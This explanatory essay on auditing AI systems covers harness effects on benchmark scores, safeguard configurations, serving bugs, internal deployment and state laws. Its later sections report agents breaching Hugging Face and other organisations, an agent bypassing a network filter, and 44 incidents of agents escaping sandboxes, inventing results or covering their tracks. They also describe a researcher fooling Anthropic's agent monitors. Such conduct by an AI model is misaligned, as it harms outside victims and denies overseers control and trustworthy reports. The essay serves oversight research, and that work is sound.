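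Scaffolds have large effects on long tasks. *Why benchmarking is hard* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that switching only the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Gaps between leading models are often smaller.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A much larger effect appeared on 3 September 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a set of puzzle games. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The games, introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), come with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with human testers.

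Both harnesses give the model the current state of the game, and the model reasons privately before it chooses an action. At the next step, the Standard harness gives the model the notes it saved but not its earlier private reasoning. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, using features OpenAI built for managing long conversations. When the conversation grows too long, it applies compaction, which replaces earlier material with a summary.

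ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra got 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness and 99.9% at high effort in the adapter, so the two headline scores differ in effort as well as harness. At maximum effort in both, the gap is 35.9 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. Smaller differences in the table are less reliable because ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average. The drop from 99.9% at high effort to 98.6%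 at maximum may be chance, and so may the odd result that low effort did worse than none.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar experiment that OpenAI had already run on an earlier model. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the benchmark, OpenAI's engineers looked at how the official harness handled memory. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with that harness. When the engineers retained its reasoning and turned on compaction, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with this result.

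An auditor should choose between Astra's scores according to what her readers want to know. If they want to compare developers, 62.7% is the better figure, because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. If they want to know what Astra is capable of, she should use 99.9%, because a malicious user would have no reason to switch off features that help the model. Neither score predicts the results a particular business will get, since those depend on whether its own software retains the model's reasoning. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, but it can only recommend them to outside programmers, some of whom still use an older interface.

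A fair objection to the higher score is that if every developer supplies its own harness, the benchmark may end up measuring how much engineering effort developers put into the benchmark itself. The Tunisian technology site Noqta reports that when ARC Prize tried a harness built around particular public games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any API customer can use but rejects harnesses made to solve the benchmark. This rule is sensible for a leaderboard but less suitable for an audit of dangerous capabilities, because a determined attacker may well build a scaffold for one specific target.

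Another configuration may be even more capable on other tasks. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and tracking patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

Readers soon lost track of these distinctions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without naming the harness in that sentence. Many news reports then compared 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted doing so. The like-for-like comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

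### Fable and Mythos: one audited object or two?

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same weights but have different safeguards, so someone auditing weights would count them as one object, while someone auditing configured systems would count at least two. Fable's filters block some work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos's filters are looser. Mythos itself has more than one configuration, because Anthropic has one access programme that relaxes the biology safeguards and plans to offer Mythos through another that relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards.

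The two model names do not reliably show which configuration Anthropic tested. The Anthropic system card describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having no safeguards, which is useful shorthand for a test of raw capability. The chapter on harmful requests uses the two names interchangeably unless the text distinguishes them, in which case "Mythos" means the API without a system prompt. In a later test of the full system, Mythos ran with every filter except those for cybersecurity. If an auditor reported only the name, readers could not tell which of these three configurations was tested.

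Routing further complicates the comparison, because Fable's filters may send a request they detect as risky to an older model instead of refusing it. In Fable 5, the predecessor launched in June 2026, this design affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, by Anthropic's account. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Fable's score partly reflects another model's work, since Claude Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks on which Fable's safeguards had intervened. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic gave Fable a zero whenever the safeguards intervened. A change to a filter could therefore affect Fable's scores on the two benchmarks quite differently.

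Testing Mythos alone gives a rough worst case for how much Fable could help an attacker, since Fable has the same weights and more filters. It doesn't give a worst case for every kind of behaviour. Anthropic repeated its automated audit of the model's conduct with filters and fallback in place, and found that falling back to older models made results slightly worse on several measures. Those models were less capable of giving dangerous help but also somewhat less well behaved.

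Safeguards also change after release. Anthropic reported in September that its newest biology filters, which it had put on both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, fired 85% less often on harmless basic questions than the filters that launched with Fable 5 in June. This was probably an improvement for users, but an audit of Fable 5's biology filters at launch would by then have described filters that Anthropic had replaced, even though the product's name and weights were the same.

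For most purposes, then, Fable and Mythos are two audited objects that share only the evidence from tests of the bare weights. Results from tests of filters, routing or ordinary use apply only to the configuration tested.

### A changed prompt and three serving faults

Anthropic planned the differences between Fable and Mythos and announced them. Other changes of configuration come as a surprise even to the developer.

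Elon Musk's company xAI runs a version of its chatbot, Grok, that answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its normal review and changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, to make it give a specific answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

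On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update to software that sat between X and the model, saying that for 16 hours old instructions had made Grok liable to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. It stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Outsiders have only xAI's word for this explanation and for its account of the May incident. If both accounts are right, tests of the model alone on the day of either incident would have missed the problem, and so would an audit of the full system a week earlier.

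Serving software, which runs the model's weights, caused a subtler failure at Anthropic. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September of that year.

The first began on 5 August, when the system started sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted.

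On 25 August Anthropic introduced a second bug by misconfiguring some servers, which caused Claude to occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions or make obvious errors in code. The third bug came from an attempted repair. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token and then picks one. Engineers rewrote this step and removed an old workaround they thought was unnecessary. The workaround had been hiding a flaw in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. Without it, the system sometimes discarded the most probable token. The error appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on.

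Anthropic's usual benchmarks and safety tests did not pick up what users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An outside auditor would probably have done no better. Suppose she had sent 100 requests to Sonnet 4 in mid-August, when the first bug affected 0.8% of them. If each request had independently faced that risk, the chance that she would never have reached a wrong server is:

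0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

The real chance of missing the bug was higher, because Anthropic's "sticky" routing usually kept users on the right server if their first request went there. It also depended on where the tester bought access. On Google's cloud service, misrouting affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so a tester there would almost certainly have missed the bug. She would have tested the same weights and recorded the same model name as a tester using Anthropic's own API.

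### Counting configurations

Suppose a product has three effort levels, two safeguard settings, four sets of tools, five system prompts and two routing rules. The number of configurations is:

3 × 2 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 240

If the auditor runs each configuration ten times to allow for randomness, a single task takes 2,400 runs. ARC Prize's twelve Astra results cost about $359,000, or nearly $30,000 each. At that price, running the whole benchmark 2,400 times would cost about $72 million.

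The obvious economy is to pick a baseline and change one layer at a time. That takes the baseline plus eleven variations, or 120 runs, but it works only if the effects of the layers add up. Astra's scores allow a check. Take the Standard harness at maximum effort, 62.7%, as the baseline. Cutting effort to none lowers the score by 27.5 points, and switching to the adapter raises it by 35.9. If the effects were additive, Astra with the adapter and no effort would score:

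62.7 − 27.5 + 35.9 = 71.1

It actually scored 96.7%. Effort made a large difference with one harness and hardly any with the other, and an auditor who tested the layers separately would have been wrong by more than 25 points. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because all six adapter scores were within 3.2 points of one another.

Software testers use a compromise called pairwise testing. They choose configurations so that every value of each setting appears at least once with every value of every other setting. In this example, 20 well-chosen configurations are enough, for a total of 200 runs. The auditor might then notice that effort and harness interact, but she could still miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings are combined, such as one prompt with one tool and the filters off.

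### Which configurations to test

An auditor who can't test everything might test the most capable configuration she can find. This suits questions about severe misuse, since a model that can't complete an attack with the best available tools and no filters is unlikely to complete one with weaker tools or with filters on. But it can be hard to tell which configuration is the most capable. In early July 2026, a careful tester might have taken Sol's 7.8% as a fair measure of its ability at unfamiliar games. Turning every setting up may not produce the most capable configuration either, because more effort sometimes lowers accuracy and the best scaffold for one task may be useless for another. Her result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and a better scaffold could raise it. It is also little evidence of whether the filters work, and the most capable configuration may not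 be the worst behaved.

She could instead test the configuration that most people use, which would suit a customer who wants to know what to expect. The developer can find it in its usage records, though it may differ by product, as Fable's default effort does. But harm often comes from unusual settings. A test of Fable 5 in a typical session would probably have left out the fallback to Opus 4.8, because the safeguards intervened in so few sessions. A business that connects a model to its payment system may also have the most to lose, even if it is only one customer in ten thousand.

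A third approach is to certify a stated range. The auditor lists the permitted values for each layer, tests some of the combinations, and gives a conclusion that covers every permitted combination until the developer uses a value not on the list. This fits Brundage and colleagues' view that audit findings should state the conditions under which they are valid, and it spares the developer a new audit for every small adjustment. The drawback is a weaker conclusion. If the range for Fable 5.1 included both the API without a prompt and claude.ai, the auditor could promise a harmless rate of only about 94.7%, even though the rate on claude.ai is 99.5%. She would also be assuming that untested combinations behave like the tested ones, which is risky given Astra's scores.

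Some layers don't have a range that anyone can write down. API customers write their own system prompts in any words they like, so the auditor can certify the developer's prompts but not the customers'. The auditor also wouldn't think to list the compiler flaw at Anthropic, and Grok's prompt in May 2025 would have been outside any range xAI had agreed to. A certificate with a stated range would at least have made clear that it didn't cover the May prompt, provided somebody noticed the change.

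A stated range is the most honest of the three bases for a general report, because readers can see which settings the conclusion depends on. For dangers such as help with cyberattacks, the auditor should also test the most capable configuration she can build, with the filters off, and report that result separately. Usage records can then help her decide where in the range to do most of her runs.

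## Internal deployments and audits of the whole company

Customers know that Fable and Mythos exist, so an outsider can at least ask Anthropic about them. But developers' staff also make heavy use of models that their companies have never announced. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that developed it, whether or not the model is ever sold.

### What a release audit leaves out

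According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents are models that work through long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI estimates that, working alone, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the servers that run its models.

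Such jobs need permissions that a public chatbot doesn't have. An agent can launch a training run only if it has access to the company's computing cluster, and an agent that edits the serving code could affect every customer. Staff also switch off filters to test for dangerous abilities. The internal version of a model may therefore be able to do more damage than the version on sale, even when the weights are the same.

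Outside assessors have mostly centered their work on model releases. METR, the nonprofit that tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its launch, lists its assessments in *Featured Research*. In October 2026 the list had 22 entries, including 15 evaluations of particular models and only one assessment of whole companies.

An auditor who waits for a company to release its models will test some late and never test others. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, lists three Anthropic models codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively, and had released none by early November. An auditor who tested models as Anthropic released them that autumn would have tested Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 but none of these three.

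An audit that covers only released models can miss the ones that matter most. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own risk report, cites a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2, which Anthropic had held back, scored 62.8%, while Mythos 5, which it had released to approved users, scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz sees several plausible good reasons for holding Model 2 back, for example that it might be specialised for internal work or too dangerous to sell. Whatever the reason, an auditor who tested only the released models would have underestimated how far AI could speed up Anthropic's research.

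### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's list has one company-wide entry, its own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

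Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including the raw chain of thought. This is the text in which a model reasons before it answers, and developers often hide it from customers. Each company also supplied a wide range of unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which of their secrets it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

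METR sorted its evidence into means (what harmful things agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would stop them). It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it robust against a serious effort to shut it down.

METR chose to assess companies rather than models well before the pilot. In its *Progress Report* (2025), it planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company "as an entity" and then combine the results into an assessment of the industry. After the pilot, in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR called periodic company assessments much more promising for this risk than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. The reason is that an agent can start a rogue deployment as soon as staff give it the necessary permissions, which may be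 months before any customer can buy it.

Some of the evidence concerned Anthropic's monitoring and could not have come from testing a model's weights. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. Posing as a misbehaving agent, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR also judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they could have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so a current model, whose reasoning they can read, would find the same trick very hard.

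METR acknowledges that any company in the pilot could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its unpublished information. If six companies had joined and two had left after reading uncomfortable private reports, the public report would look the same as it does now. There is no evidence that this happened, but a reader cannot rule it out.

Companies could also redact or anonymise unpublished information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it admits was subjective. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it needs good relations with developers to get access, and it acknowledges that this influenced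 the pilot's design.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, although they saw a draft a week before publication. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements and stands by its conclusions, but accepts that it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It calls the work a pilot assessment. Companies could leave the pilot unnoticed, and a financial auditor whose clients could do the same would struggle to call her work an audit.

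### Sixty-four days

METR published the report on 19 May 2026. The window had closed on 16 March, so the lag was:

15 days in March + 30 in April + 19 in May = 64 days

Evidence from the first day of the window was 92 days old by then. During the 64 days, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to its partners and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported AISI's view that GPT-5.5 was the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. METR's report described AI as it stood in March, so people who read it in May did not get a current account of the strongest AI.

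The release dates may exaggerate the problem a little. METR saw internal models, and a model released in April may already have been in use inside the company in March. But the company may also have kept training it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so a finding about an internal checkpoint might not have held for the released version.

METR at least said how its conclusion would go out of date. It expected agents to become able to make rogue deployments substantially more robust in the coming months, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. There is no public record of that exercise yet, and METR's list had no second four-company report in late October.

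On 5 November METR published a narrower report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which covered one company and mostly one question. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so this time it published only seven days after finishing its work. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

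On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had issued the risk report in August, covering models as of 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Outsiders therefore learned of this possibility 113 days after the coverage date, by which time Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models.

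### Break-ins during testing and training

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model library, during a test of their hacking skills. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI initially said that its internal agents had acted on their own to steal the solutions to a benchmark. METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought they were trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

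Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models, one of them internal, had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot.

In these cases, the harm didn't come from a product that a customer was using. An auditor could have tested every filter on ChatGPT in June without finding the fault, because the weak point was the sandbox, the closed-off environment in which OpenAI ran its tests. The victims weren't OpenAI's customers in that test and had never agreed to any terms with the agents' operators. A release audit could also have come too late. Developers test for dangerous skills before release to decide whether a model is safe to sell, but here the test itself did the damage, so an auditor who arrived between testing and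 launch couldn't have prevented it.

METR's four-company report had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately went against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a sandbox, inventing results or covering their tracks. This number can't be turned into a rate, because METR gathered the incidents from system cards, companies' private reports and its own tests, and nobody knows how many went unnoticed or unreported. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. In the cases it collected, agents were mostly cheating on hard tasks, either to finish them or to look as if they had.

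After the Hugging Face break-in, METR urged companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would need to run the models involved and analyse their training data. They could do so only if the company had kept the exact checkpoint and a record of its permissions and safeguards. A company may have little reason to keep these for an experimental model it never meant to sell.

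### Legal duties on internal use

Lawmakers have begun to cover internal use, but their public reporting rules still center on release. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and access for outside research or evaluation doesn't count. A company could therefore let thousands of employees use a model for a year without having to publish a transparency report on it.

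Other duties in the Illinois act do cover internal use, and they apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", which the act does not define. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state's emergency agency a summary of any assessment it has made of these risks. From 2028, it must also hire an outside auditor each year to check that it complies.

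According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028. The public won't see the quarterly summaries, which are exempt from freedom of information requests. Three months is also a long time at the current pace of training. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, so one quarterly summary might have to cover two of them.

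The threshold for "catastrophic" risk is also high. There must be a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, and the state's reporting form will include a question about whether internal use was involved. It's unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in would have qualified had the law been in force. Nobody died or was physically hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to subvert its controls, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. The agents were in an evaluation designed to elicit hacking, and it's debatable whether that counts as one designed to elicit such deception.

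California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses much of the same wording. It also ties public reports to third-party access, requires large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks, and has them send summaries of internal-use assessments to the state every three months by default. It allows 15 days for most incident reports and does not require an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three states' laws substantially harmonised. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that all three define catastrophic risk consistently and include risk from a developer's own development, storage and use of a model. The laws can therefore apply to a model that has never been sold.

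The European Union's position is less clear. Most duties in its AI Act begin when a developer places a model on the market, and the act exempts research, testing and development before that point. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation, also excludes a developer's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. However, a developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must assess and reduce risks that arise from its development as well as from its sale and use. Developers who have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have agreed to do this throughout the model's life. A model that a company never sells could still fall outside all of these rules. It is debatable, for example, whether an internal coding model that writes most of the software behind a company's products is "essential"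 to providing them.

### The case for auditing the company

Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing the whole company mainly on the grounds that narrower audits lead readers into abstraction errors. They also argue that auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest to see, often without meaning to, and that this may not be where the risk is. If the developer chooses which model to submit, it can choose a well-behaved one. If the audit covers the whole company, every model is in scope, and the auditor can report any that the developer leaves out.

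Brundage and colleagues want auditors who draw conclusions about a whole company to examine its computing hardware and governance (who makes decisions, and how) as well as its models and systems. Evidence about governance helps an auditor judge how far to trust the other information she receives. Hardware records can reveal models that nobody mentioned, because training a model takes a lot of computing power.

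Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips. Over a four-week window they provide:

100,000 × 24 × 28 = 67.2 million chip-hours

The auditor can match 98% of the company's chip-hours to logged jobs. The remaining 2% is about 1.34 million chip-hours, enough for two runs that each train an existing model further on 2,000 chips for two weeks (672,000 chip-hours per run). Hardware records can therefore rule out a large secret training run much more convincingly than a secret fine-tuned variant. In METR's pilot, the companies supplied the models that counted as their most capable. A company has a harder time selecting what the auditor sees when the audit covers the whole company, but an auditor without good hardware records still has to trust the company's list of models.

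The other attraction of auditing the company is its stability, although much of what an auditor would want to conclude about it can still change. Anthropic was recognisably the same company in October as in March, while its models had changed several times. But METR's conclusion about the four companies rested on what their agents could do in March, and METR expected the answer to change within months. Findings about procedures may last longer, though incidents can overturn those too. OpenAI's documented staff time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, growing faster after the Hugging Face break-in, so an auditor's account of OpenAI's safety work from the spring would have needed serious revision by the autumn.

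A company-level conclusion is also less useful for choosing a product. A hospital can't tell from METR's report whether a particular model gives safe advice about drug doses, because METR didn't assess this. It also can't tell which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards against rogue agents, because METR kept its reports on individual companies private, avoided public comparisons, and published a conclusion mostly about the industry.

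Access is a more serious obstacle. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest takes a few weeks to a few months and mainly covers one system, which the auditor tests using an API and some internal documents. The next takes at least months and adds interviews across the company, records of how it allocates computing, and deeper access to its main systems. The top two involve years of continuous oversight with full access to all models, and only these aim to deal with a company that deliberately deceives its auditor. Brundage and colleagues accept that neither is feasible yet, so they are recommending company-wide conclusions before the methods that would support the most confident ones exist. Several of them also work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, so METR's choice of the same audited object isn't independent support for theirs.

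When auditors get deeper access to a company, readers may be able to check less of what they report. Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models and interview its researchers for the November assessment, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but it also suits a company about to sell shares to the public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed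 estimates. Outsiders can often repeat a test of a released model, but they can't do the same with METR's assessment of Anthropic, so they have to decide how much they trust METR.

The company is still the right thing to audit for the danger that METR studied, because whether agents can run unnoticed depends as much on company facts, such as their permissions and who is watching, as on their weights. A configured system is better for answering a customer's question. An auditor can help both kinds of reader by attaching to her company-level conclusion an inventory of the models she found, the ones she tested, and the dates. METR partly did this by listing Anthropic's unreleased models with the months in which their training ended, but its codenames are not the ones Anthropic uses internally. If Anthropic sells Model 3 next year under another name, customers won't know that METR has already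 examined it unless one of the two organisations tells them.

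## Deciding when a change calls for a new audit

If Anthropic trains Model 3 for another month and then sells it, someone will have to decide whether METR has examined that product or only a predecessor. Regulators, lawmakers and developers have written several tests for this. Some determine whether a changed system counts as new, and others determine whether it must be examined again. An auditor can't assume that both kinds of test will give the same answer, because a system can legally count as the same one even after a change has made her findings false.

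### Measuring how far a model has moved

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked outside experts when a modified model should count as new under the EU's AI Act. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, concluded that there is no objective and meaningful place to draw the line. They mention the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same after its owners replace every part. A developer could likewise move a model to new chips and rewrite the code that runs it without changing its answers. They therefore suggest looking at how much the model's behaviour has changed.

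One way to measure this is to compare capability profiles. Testers give each version questions of graded difficulty and estimate how strong it is in four broad cognitive abilities. They then add up the differences between the two sets of scores:

d = |difference in ability 1| + |difference in ability 2| + |difference in ability 3| + |difference in ability 4|

Suppose one update raises all four ability scores by 0.1 and another raises a single score by 0.4. The distance, which is the sum of the differences, is 0.4 in both cases. Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider using only the largest single difference, which would be 0.1 for the first update and 0.4 for the second. They prefer the sum because, over a series of updates that push in the same direction, the individual distances add up to the total distance. An auditor who is worried about one dangerous skill would probably prefer the largest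 difference. Even that could miss a jump in a specific skill such as virology, because four broad abilities describe a model only coarsely.

The other way is to compare the two versions' answers question by question. Raw agreement is misleading here, since two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of the questions, however different they are otherwise. Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA) corrects for this:

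CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

To find the observed agreement on one multiple-choice question, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the results. She then averages over all the questions. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and every question has k options, it is:

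p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) ÷ (k − 1)

A CAPA of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than between unrelated models, and −1 means perfect disagreement. In a simpler version, each model gives its chosen answer a probability of 1. Suppose the original and the altered model each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. The expected agreement is:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.6533

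If they choose the same answer on 90% of the questions, CAPA is:

(0.90 − 0.6533) ÷ (1 − 0.6533) ≈ 0.71

If the two versions choose the same answer on only 70% of questions, CAPA falls to about 0.13. Both versions still score 80%, so their capability profiles could be identical, even though they agree only slightly more often than two unrelated models with that accuracy would. An altered model's profile can also change more than its CAPA, if the model repeats the original's answers up to some level of difficulty and then does much better on the next level.

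Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles, because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by their wide range of tasks and CAPA depends heavily on which questions the tester picks. That dependence can help an auditor with a narrow question, since she can choose questions about drug doses if her conclusion was about drug doses. But she may have trouble getting the answer probabilities from outside the company, and the simpler version of CAPA is a weaker guide to how a model will behave in use. Neither method directly measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter users, would probably have barely changed its capability profile. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of such tendencies but leave the details to future work.

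Testing every altered model is slow, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies, which are facts about the alteration that might predict its effect. These include its cost, the computing power it used, the amount and variety of its training data, and its strength, such as how many of the weights changed. The proxy has to suit the method of alteration. For example, quantisation makes a model cheaper to run by storing its weights with less numerical precision. It uses no training data, and the researchers don't consider its cost or computing power meaningful measures either, so only its strength, such as a cut from 8 bits per weight to 4, could serve as a proxy.

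They also point out that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. A regulator would therefore have to run experiments to find out how well each proxy works for each method. They describe such experiments but did not run them. The regulator would alter several models by varying amounts, measure how much each model's profile changes, and set a limit on the proxy only if it predicts that change well.

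They also did not set a threshold for either approach. Some threshold is necessary because even an unaltered model varies a little between runs. But its level depends on the law's purpose, which they regard as a matter for policymakers, and they lacked data on how many altered models would count as new under each possible threshold.

### "Substantial modification" in EU law

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must put it through a conformity assessment before selling it. The assessment checks that the system meets the act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment if anyone later makes a "substantial modification", which the act defines without a numerical threshold. An outside company that makes such a modification becomes the provider of the modified system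 and takes on the provider's duties.

Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already on the market or in service is substantial if the provider's initial assessment did not foresee or plan for it, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that the assessment covered. Under Article 43(4), changes to systems that continue to learn after sale don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation.

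The definition is close to what an auditor needs, because it ties the need for new work to what the earlier assessment covered. It also gives providers some control over when a new assessment is required, since a provider that foresees many changes in its first assessment will need fewer assessments later. An auditor using a similar rule would have to check that the developer had assessed the changes it claimed to foresee, because it is easy to write a long list of possible changes.

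CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, examines some hard cases. In one, a retailer buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the system to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. This is likely to be a substantial modification if it wasn't anticipated in the assessment. CERRE finds no clear answer if the department only extends the system to every advertised job, retrains it on the last twelve months of applications, or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist in the settings menu, or if the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one.

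The CERRE paper recommends that the EU's AI Office publish examples of changes that do and do not count, sorted by whether they happen in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the arrangements for human oversight. CERRE also wants the rule to exclude routine updates, so that providers aren't afraid to improve their products. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series of papers, and companies that update software constantly would benefit from such a reading. The concern is still reasonable, because a rule that made every repair expensive would leave known faults in place for longer.

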